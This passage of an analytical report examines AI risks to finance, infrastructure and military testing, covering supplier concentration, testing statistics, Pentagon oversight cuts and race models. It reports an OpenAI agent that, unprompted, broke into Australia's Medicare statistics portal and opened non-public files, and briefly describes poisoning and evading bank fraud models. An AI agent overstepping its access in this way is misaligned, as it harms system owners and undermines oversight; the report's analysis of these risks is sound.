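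The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. Knight had also moved the old function's order counter in 2005 without testing whether the function still worked. Before the market opened, an automatic system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers malfunction too. An operator who plans to switch off a faulty AI system and return to the old one should also test that step.

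### Firms that share a supplier

In the 2024 survey, outside companies supplied about a third of financial firms' AI uses. The three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. When one bank's systems fail, its customers can often pay with another bank's card, but not if both banks depend on the supplier that failed.

An outage at the supplier's data centre, a bad update or a break-in by an attacker could make fraud checks, customer service and perhaps loan decisions stop or go wrong at many banks on the same morning. Banks could not quickly change suppliers, since each would have to connect and test a new model. By comparison, the Pentagon allowed itself six months to stop using Claude. If many banks tried to switch at once, the remaining suppliers might not have enough computing power for them all.

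British law lets regulators set rules for "critical third parties", companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring the big AI and cloud companies under these rules before the end of 2026. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was pleased with the Bank's testing but "perplexed" by the Treasury's inaction.

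The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is the closest analogy for a bad update, though again the fault was not in an AI model. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July it sent customers a small file of new rules for detecting attacks. The rules used 21 pieces of information, but the program that read them supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing piece, it accessed memory it should not have and crashed the computer.

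CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they relied on. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct cost to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The crashes affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they did so much damage because large organisations that provide essential services had bought the same product.

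CrowdStrike had tested earlier files of this type, but those files accepted any value for the 21st piece of information, so the tests did not reveal the mismatch. For the new file, the company relied on an automatic checker, which was also faulty. It did not install the file on test computers or send it to a few customers before releasing it to the rest. If it had started with 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

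CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, because customers want protection from new attacks as soon as possible. People who want the Pentagon to update its models faster than an enemy can adapt make the same argument. But releasing the file to 1% of customers for an hour first would have reduced protection very little, and it would have exposed a fault that appeared at once, though not a backdoor that activates only on a signal.

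### Deceiving the models that screen payments and loans

Banks use AI to decide which payments look fraudulent and which borrowers will probably repay. Criminals already have good reasons to deceive these models, and they can practise by opening accounts, making small payments of different kinds and noting which ones the bank blocks. They can then work out roughly what the model flags and disguise larger thefts as ordinary shopping.

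Successful frauds can also corrupt the next version of the model. If nobody reports a stolen payment, the bank may record it as genuine and use it as training data, so the model learns that such payments are safe. This is a form of data poisoning that doesn't require breaking into the bank. Credit models have a similar weakness. Fraudsters can invent borrowers, repay small loans for a year or two to earn good scores, and then borrow as much as possible from several lenders and disappear.

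A hostile government might prefer to make a bank's fraud-detection model block honest customers. Suppose a bank handles 20 million payments a day and wrongly blocks 20,000 of them, or 0.1%. If an attacker makes fraud look so much like normal spending that the model wrongly blocks 2%, 400,000 legitimate payments fail every day. The bank can relax the model and let more fraud through, or keep it strict and anger its customers. Either way, people may start to wonder whether their money is safe.

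Ordinary fraud of this sort is common, but banks usually contain it with spending limits, human investigators and refunds. The losses build up gradually and do not threaten the whole financial system. There is no public case of a government using a bank's own fraud model to cause a panic. A government would have to do this at several large banks at once, which would be much easier if they all used the same model.

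### An agent that nobody had attacked

AI can also cause a security incident without an opponent. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent opened both public and non-public files. No published account suggests that anyone had tampered with the agent or told it to break in.

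The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the breach unacceptable, and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company had taken to disclose it. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra as well as at OpenAI.

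This was a fairly harmless place for an agent to go wrong, because a statistics portal doesn't pay for treatment or run machinery. But the agent did not belong to the Australian government, so the government could not have tested it before use or limited what it was allowed to do. Advice to infrastructure owners mostly concerns AI they install themselves, but they also have to protect their systems against other people's agents, including ones whose users mean no harm.

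The three-month delay makes it harder to learn from failures of systems already in use. If the same agent had tried similar things elsewhere in July and August, other governments would not have known to look for them.

### Why checking works for hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center has found a good way to use AI in a job where mistakes can kill people. Its forecasters normally predict an active storm's path and strength every six hours, up to five days ahead. They consult many computer models, which have included AI models since June 2025, but people still write the official forecast. Afterwards the center works out where the storm went, calculates how far off each forecast was, and publishes its forecasters' errors alongside the models'.

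This gives forecasters a clear idea of how much to trust each model. In the 2025 season, for example, Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms very well. The center scores path and strength separately, so forecasters can rely on a model more for one than for the other, and they can keep using their other tools while they find out which.

The method works because everyone can see within days how accurate a forecast was. A storm that lasts a week gets about 28 forecasts, so even a single season produces hundreds of comparisons. Most importantly, forecasters' trust in a model does not affect a hurricane's course. The average error on past storms is therefore a good guide to the error on the next one. However, a few seasons may not include the rarest and most dangerous storms, and a warming climate slowly changes what normal storms are like.

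Grid operators can use the same method for forecasts of demand and sunshine, since they learn the true figures within hours. It works less well for a safety system that has to act once in ten years, because there are hardly any outcomes to check. It also works badly for fraud detection. A bank can count the payments it wrongly blocked but may never learn about some of the thefts it missed, and thieves change their methods when the model improves.

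An opponent could interfere with weather forecasts by falsifying readings from buoys or satellites. The forecasting center would discover the error afterwards, but the attacker would need only one wrong forecast, on the day a fleet had to decide whether to leave port.

### Why there has been no disaster yet

Sceptics can reply that these dangers are still mostly hypothetical. As of early December 2026, no publicly known failure of an AI system has caused a major blackout, poisoned a city's water or set off a financial crisis. The Bank of England's policy committee judged in July that the British financial system had "remained resilient" through a turbulent period, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

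The sceptics also have good reasons to expect this to continue. Engineers built grids to survive lightning, broken cables and human error, and the same protective devices work whether or not AI caused the fault. Stock exchanges can halt trading. An opponent who wants to cut off a city's electricity may find it easier to steal an engineer's password, as the hackers in Ukraine did, than to study the utility's AI.

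Fears about hackers using AI have also gone beyond the evidence. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said the company might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". By July the Bank's committee had concluded that recent models increased the risk to financial stability. The trade body UK Finance notes that in government tests the newest models carried out multi-step attacks with little human help. But those tests did not show that the models could reliably break into well-defended targets.

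A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 30 countries had each used AI in their grids for two years without a disaster. We could be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster in any one grid was below about 5% a year. But a 5% chance would still mean one or two disasters a year across the 30 countries, on average. The calculation also treats the grids as independent, although some of them buy from the same suppliers. And we could infer little from it about what an opponent might do in a war.

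The record also comes mostly from AI that gives advice, with older systems and experienced staff to fall back on. It is a good reason to keep using AI that way, but it is much weaker evidence about grids that AI would run by itself, which Yu found were not yet common anywhere.

Regulators could learn more by counting smaller failures, such as the times an operator had to overrule an AI system or switch it off. These probably happen often enough to measure, and New York's audit would be a good opportunity to ask about them.

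## Whether testing can keep up with deployment

AI developers often replace their models before anyone has had time to test them thoroughly. Testers can speed up much of their work, but not all of it. In 2025, the Pentagon also cut the staff of DOT&E, its independent office for operational testing.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its trials, and each trial is independent. It will get through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, testers need enough clean trials that a system at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of the same result. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

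p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 300 clean trials the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and more if anything goes wrong:

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
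| 5 | 105,000 |

Good systems can fail this test by bad luck. A system that fails on average once in 30,000 trials is three times as reliable as it has to be, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. One that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has a 74% chance.

Running 30,000 live trials at 20 a day would take just over four years. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they killed people no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

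Many jobs don't need a very low failure rate, and a language model can answer thousands of test questions in an hour. Testing is slow mainly when failures must be very rare, when each trial uses real equipment, or when an expert has to judge every answer.

### Why old results stop applying

The 3/n rule applies only to the version that testers ran. After an update, they can either test the new version from scratch or compare it with the old one. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting that an update has doubled the failure rate, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the old rate was 1%, they need roughly 1,800 trials of each version. If it was 1 in 10,000, they need about 185,000 of each, so comparing versions doesn't reduce the amount of testing when failures are rare.

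Skipping the tests lets small risks build up. If each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, twelve untested updates have a 46% chance of introducing at least one.

The rule also assumes that the system will meet the same mix of situations in use as it did in testing. Suppose one combination of paint and viewing angle always makes a target recogniser fail, but turns up by chance in only one trial in a million. Thirty thousand random trials have a 97% chance of missing it. An opponent who discovers the combination could use it on every mission, raising the failure rate from one in a million to nearly 100%.

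### Releasing in stages and watching the results

Developers can release a new version to a few users first. If ten drones fly 100 missions each with it, those 1,000 flights have a 99% chance of revealing a fault that affects one flight in 200, but only about a 10% chance of revealing one that affects one in 10,000.

A safer first stage is to run the new version in shadow mode, where it makes recommendations that nobody acts on. An air-defence system could classify thousands of passing aircraft this way without endangering any of them, and engineers could compare its answers with what the aircraft turned out to be. Shadow mode can't show how operators would react to the new version's advice, or how an enemy would react to what it did.

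After a system is released, somebody still has to check a sample of its answers. Suppose it normally gets 2% of its answers wrong, and analysts check 50 random answers a day. They will find about one mistake a day. If the enemy changes its camouflage and the error rate rises to 10%, they will find about five a day and should notice almost at once. If they check only five answers a day, the same change will take them from about one mistake every ten days to one every two days, and they might need a week or two to be sure that anything has changed.

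Monitoring like this works only if analysts can find out the right answer. They can photograph a vehicle again, but they may never learn whether a model correctly judged what a foreign government intended. Monitoring also detects an attack only after it has begun. If an opponent has saved a flaw for the first day of a war, operators must be able to switch to another system before the damage is done for monitoring to be useful.

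### Red teams that keep working

A red team looks for the worst case directly. If it finds nothing, the owner should be somewhat reassured, but how much depends on the team's skill. Let q be the chance, before the search, that the system has a flaw an opponent could use, and d the chance that the team would find such a flaw. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a flaw exists is

q × (1 − d) ÷ [q × (1 − d) + 1 − q].

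If q is 50% and the team would find 60% of such flaws, a search that finds none lowers the chance that one exists to 29%. If the team would find only 10% of them, the chance falls only to 47%, so the owner learns almost nothing from the search.

Owners can measure *d* by planting flaws and counting how many the team finds. They can also estimate the total number of flaws by hiring two teams that don't share notes. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* of the flaws are the same, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. For example, if the teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, the estimate is 30. They have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. For AI systems, the estimate tends to be too low because both teams will find the easy flaws and may miss the same hard ones.

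A team that tests a system only once, before release, cannot assess later versions. A standing team can keep its successful attacks and rerun them on each update, and AI agents can now do some of that work overnight. The physical exercises are much slower. DARPA's SABER programme will take about two years, during which a commercial developer might replace its model several times. SABER's tools will probably stay useful longer than its findings about any particular model.

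### Simulation

Simulated trials are cheap enough to run by the million, but they are useful only as far as the simulator behaves like the real world. If it gives the wrong result in a share g of situations, then

real failure rate ≤ failure rate in simulation + g.

Three million simulated flights without a failure would show that a drone fails less than once in a million flights in the simulator. But if the simulator mispredicts one flight in a thousand, the drone could still fail about once in a thousand real flights. By the same 3/n rule, testers would need about 3,000 real flights that all matched the simulator's predictions to show that its error rate, g, is below one in a thousand.

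Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Testers can search a million simulated flights for the few dozen that nearly ended in disaster, then use their limited real flights to test similar situations. But they will still miss failures caused by an enemy's new jammer that nobody has yet seen and added to the simulator.

### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof avoids the problem of sampling because it can cover every input in a defined set. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. For example, the proofs show that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This kind of work used to require a great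 deal of expert labor, such as the 20 person-years needed to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system.

The new proofs are about ordinary code, not about how Claude or any other model behaves. Proving that a model recognises ambulances would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show an ambulance, and nobody knows how to write one. Proofs about neural networks are possible when the inputs are simple. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved some properties of networks designed to prevent mid-air collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and took in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. A leading language model is many millions of times larger and accepts almost any text.

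Proofs can do more for the software around a model. DARPA tested this in an earlier programme, HACMS, which put seL4 on an uncrewed helicopter. A red team began with control of one section of the helicopter's mission computer and could not break out of it to interfere with the flight. If an AI model ran in such a section, an opponent who took over the model could still make it give bad answers but could not use it to take over the rest of the computer.

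A proof also holds only if its assumptions do. Software proven to keep a drone within a permitted area can still let it leave if an enemy falsifies the satellite signals the drone navigates by.

With these methods, testers can keep up with frequent updates to office software and with the common faults of many other systems. They can't yet promise that a new model will fail less than once in 10,000 uses against a capable opponent, and certainly not within 30 days of its release. How close they get depends partly on the number of testers.

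### The cuts at DOT&E

Congress created DOT&E in 1983. The armed services test their own weapons and write the first evaluations. DOT&E reviews their test plans, writes a separate assessment and reports to Congress every year. This gives Congress an opinion from people who don't work for the service that wants the weapon.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink, and news organisations have since published several figures for the size of the cut. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* covered the order when he issued it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* and Military Times (2026) used figures from a later GAO review.

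| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 126 | Authorised civilian posts before the cut, including vacancies |
| 106 | Civilian posts with someone in them, according to Breaking Defense |
| 94 | Employees before the cut, according to Defense One |
| 30 | Civilian posts that Hegseth kept |
| 45 | Total staff after the cut, apparently the 30 civilians plus 15 service members |

The figures of 94 and 106 should probably match but don't. They may come from different dates, or Defense One may have left out the administrative staff that GAO counted. The office lost about half its people, measured from 94 to 45, or about three-quarters of its authorised civilian posts, measured from 126 to 30.

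Hegseth said that an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. The 96 civilian posts he abolished can't account for most of that, since each would have had to cost more than $3 million a year to reach the full amount. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, which presumably accounts for much of the rest.

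A former senior defence official told Defense One that the smaller office was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services have their own robust testing organisations. The official would have worried more about a change to the testing standards, which the order did not seem to include. That argument was reasonable in May 2025, but it became weaker for AI in January 2026, when Hegseth's strategy let a board waive any testing requirement that Congress had not written into law.

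In *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026), GAO concluded that the cuts limited how broadly and deeply DOT&E could oversee weapons. DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, said they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would get weapons with undocumented faults. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

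Some of the gaps matter especially for AI. Military Times reports that the office is short of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming drones' radio links. Hegseth's reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although new cyber and space units gained staff faster than most of the office.

The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. (Breaking Defense instead describes 173 as the number before the removals, which fits GAO's wording less well.) The drop overstates the loss of oversight, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes removed, and others had finished testing. But in some cases DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee them.

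DOT&E's oversight list has the weakest coverage of the weapons that the Pentagon wants soonest. A route called the middle tier of acquisition lets the services skip many of the usual steps in developing and buying a weapon. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, or about 14%, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. Its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests the law requires for other programmes. GAO asked Congress to consider whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee these efforts.

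GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. A year later, that is only mildly reassuring, because the staff who lost their jobs were among those who would have looked for such faults.

Hegseth has been open about accepting some of this risk, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That can work when the extra risk is wasting money on a weapon that never enters service. But if a weapon enters service with a fault that only the enemy has found, operational risk goes up too.

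### What GAO found about AI oversight

DOT&E mostly deals with weapons. A separate office, under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, runs the Responsible AI programme, which is meant to speed up the adoption of AI systems by making them safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes problems with staffing and coordination. Seven of the ten posts in the programme's division were vacant, and officials thought the division was unlikely to fill them while the Pentagon was restructuring the office.

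A council that coordinates the work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Meanwhile, the Air Force struggled to find out how other parts of the Pentagon were handling the same problems. The council still has no charter setting how often it must meet.

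GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results:

- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Four had not identified any operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

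The Marine Corps said that its staff could not get the Responsible AI tools on classified systems, where much of the riskiest work happens. The Air Force complained that suppliers of proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

GAO's ten cases cannot represent the whole Pentagon, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four in ten would fit a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO did the survey in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy, so the gaps it found are not evidence that the strategy caused them.

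The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and deal with the staff shortage. It has been slow to finish such work before. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", but doesn't precisely define that phrase. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get instructions from its operator.

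The directive also requires testers to check that the safety features still work after a software change, using automated tests where they can. If the change gives the weapon new ways of operating, they must test those too.

Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

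These rules are close to what advocates of testing want. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate, so testers can't determine from it whether they need 300 clean trials or 30,000. It also covers weapons but not software that recommends targets to people, so Maven could help plan 13,000 strikes without going through the reviews that an autonomous drone would need.

NSPM-11 could fill some of these gaps. It gave agencies until 3 October 2026 to submit standard testing methods for national-security AI. Outsiders can judge the methods only if the government publishes them. The most useful details would be how many trials each kind of system needs, who plays the enemy, and which changes to a model require a new test.

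### The 2027 defence bill

Congress has tried to put more of this into law. The 2026 defence act already provided for a framework to assess the Pentagon's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA*. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more detailed plan in its draft of the 2027 act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

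The committee wanted to make the directive's review process a legal requirement and add criteria for testing. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets and let operators intervene. DOT&E would have to make sure they worked "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much like the accident records that Arnold and Toner recommended in 2021.

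A House subcommittee had proposed something similar in May. Its draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would also require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI that recommends or "materially influences" decisions to use force, which would include systems such as Maven. The updated policies would have to provide for rapid revalidation, or retesting after a change. Another section called for faster deployment of new models, so the subcommittee evidently thought the Pentagon could speed up deployment and still retest systems when they changed.

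The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. A later text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, whose senior posts Hegseth had abolished, and on an alternative testing pathway for some programmes. It also provides for a register of test sites and for regional test hubs. The subcommittee's draft included university and company sites in the register, which could shorten the wait for a place to test.

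The Senate committee's testing criteria, if they become law, would give DOT&E new duties but not the people to carry them out. The office has lost at least half its staff, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

### Modernising the tests and paying for them

Some analysts who want the armed forces to adopt AI faster also want them to test it more. Steckler counts testing and oversight among the barriers to adoption, but recommends modernising them instead of removing them. Steckler says the Pentagon should pay for red teams and test environments, and set clear minimum requirements for new systems. Steckler also wants it to accept more risk in development, drop failed projects quickly and reward people who report problems. These proposals fit together well, because a programme has to look for failures in order to drop them quickly.

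Kane and Chaudhry describe removing old barriers as the first half of the job. The second half is building the staff, policies and facilities that let the whole department use AI, not just a few enthusiastic offices. They argue that a country gains more from integrating a technology widely than from fielding the most advanced version first. If so, the Pentagon would lose little by spending a few weeks finding out where a model fails, and doing so might help more units use it.

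A model's reliability varies greatly between tasks, which is a good reason to test each use separately. On HalluLens, a 2025 test of how often models make things up, leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, some models invented an answer up to 94% of the time. These results may not hold for newer models.

The cost depends largely on which uses the Pentagon chooses to test. Suppose all 378 reported uses ran on models that changed every month, and testers ran 30,000 trials of every version. If a person spent one minute judging each trial, the Pentagon would need about 1,260 full-time staff. It would need only about 13 if it tested the 38 most dangerous uses and ran 3,000 trials of each version, which is still enough to show a failure rate below 0.1% in the tested conditions. The real number would be higher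 because some answers take an hour to judge and some trials need aircraft, and the Pentagon would also have to pay for red teams. Even so, the expense would be small compared with the $300 million a year the department hoped to save by shrinking DOT&E.

To choose the 38, officials would have to decide which failures matter most and how rare those failures must be. The limit they set is a political choice, but once they have set it, they can use the 3/n rule to work out how many trials to pay for.

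Steckler expects that a war with a country like China would remove many barriers to adopting AI, because officials would shorten their reviews and money would be plentiful. But some technical and industrial problems would remain, and by then it might be too late to solve them. Test ranges and experienced red teams probably take too long to build once a war has started.

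## Whether a rival's risk tolerance forces a country's hand

Some people accept that testing makes AI more reliable but argue that if China fields AI it has barely checked, the United States must do the same or fall behind. Fear of a rival has influenced governments before. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

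The argument holds only if the rival really would rely on unreliable AI, and only if copying it would leave a country better off.

### A race in which cutting corners helps

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an influential model of such a race. They had in mind the first AI powerful enough to transform the world, but thought the model could also apply to other technologies where finishing first is a large advantage.

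In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, ranging from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

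Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains s × e × ε/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

s = µ ÷ (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because differences in ability then matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping.

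If each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones take more risk to catch up. If every team knows everyone's, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is of the runner-up. Armstrong and his co-authors' formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
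| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous here, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. But when enmity and µ are both low, for example, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

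The model fits military AI imperfectly. In the model, a disaster hurts all the teams equally, whereas a missile battery that fires on friendly aircraft mostly hurts its own side and may help the enemy. A country therefore has a stronger selfish reason to test its weapons than the model's teams have to be careful. The advantage of being first is usually smaller too, because being the first to field a target recogniser seldom wins a war.

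### When a small lead decides the outcome

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

1 ÷ [1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂))],

where m measures how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. Suppose two states are equally capable and equally careful, and then one of them lowers its safety by 0.2. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 1, to 73% if m is 5 and to 98% if m is 20. States have little reason to cut corners when it gains them five percentage points, and a strong one when it makes them almost certain to win. More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous.

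Decisiveness also affects whether a race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. When luck plays a large enough part, this knowledge makes the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard. In one example calculated by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness was safer when the decisiveness parameter m was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. They also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's system can cause a disaster too, as is the case with military AI, because both armies will field their own systems.

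Nobody has measured m for military AI, but it is probably low for most uses. Ammunition, training and geography also decide battles. Kane and Chaudhry argue that integrating a technology widely matters more than having the newest version first. The exceptions would be systems that could disarm an enemy in a single strike.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 without provoking its rivals into a race. The researchers use only one case for each combination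 of information and gap between the rivals, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The missile case does show that a government can badly overestimate a rival and rush to build weapons in response.

A trailing country's behavior also depends on how hostile it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model, in which a trailing country that is weak or only moderately hostile avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. One that is both capable and very hostile is more inclined to take the risk.

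### A game with two countries

Whether to copy a reckless rival depends heavily on how often the rushed system fails, which a simple game makes clear. Two countries each decide whether to validate a new military AI system or rush it into service. The numbers show how well the country choosing a row does:

| | Rival validates | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Validate | 3 | 1, or 4 if the rival's system fails |
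| Rush | 4, or 0 if its own system fails | 2 |

Let q be the chance that a rushed system fails when only one country has rushed. If its rival validates, a country can expect a payoff of 4 × (1 − q) from rushing and 3 from validating, so it should rush only if q is below 1/4. If its rival rushes, it can expect (1 − q) + 4q, or 1 + 3q, from validating and 2 from rushing, so it should validate if q is above 1/3.

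| Chance of failure (q) | Result of rushing alone | Result of validating while the rival rushes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.3 | Rush, whatever the rival does |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.9 | Do what the rival does |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | Validate, whatever the rival does |

At 10%, the race argument is right. Both countries rush and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race this way and concludes that competition drives safety down to the lowest workable level. But the paper assumes that countries value relative capability more than absolute safety, and that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a later one. Together, these are much like assuming that q is small.

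If rushed systems fail 50% of the time, the race argument is wrong. A country whose rival rushes does better by validating than by rushing too, because a careful country can take advantage when the rival's system fails. It would still prefer a careful rival, since its payoff is 3 if both validate and averages 2.5 if only the rival rushes.

When q is between 1/4 and 1/3, a country should validate if it thinks the chance that its rival will validate is greater than 1/q − 3. This threshold is 33% when q is 30% and 85% when q is 26%, so a small improvement in the rushed system means that countries need to trust each other much more.

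Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar range in a more detailed model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assumed racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and asked how bad the catastrophe would have to be to make each state stop. If both states consider it bad enough, both pause without an agreement. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the reasoning by changing the assumptions.

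### What changes the answer

q should be the chance that a system fails when an opponent is trying to make it fail. Suppose a rushed system has a 20% chance of failing in ordinary use and a 45% chance once the rival has studied it. An official who considered only the 20% would wrongly choose to rush. Officials may also underestimate q. A country that believes q is 10% when it is really 40% will rush against a careful rival and expect 3.6, but it will get 2.4 on average, less than the 3 it would have got by not rushing.

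War also changes the payoffs. A country under attack may get 0 instead of 1 by waiting while its enemy rushes, which is roughly Ukraine's situation. In that case it should rush too unless q is above 1/2.

Faster testing has the opposite effect, because it shrinks the head start a country gets by skipping tests. If a successful rusher gets only 3.5 and the country that validated gets 2, validating is the best choice whatever the rival does, as long as q is above about 14%.

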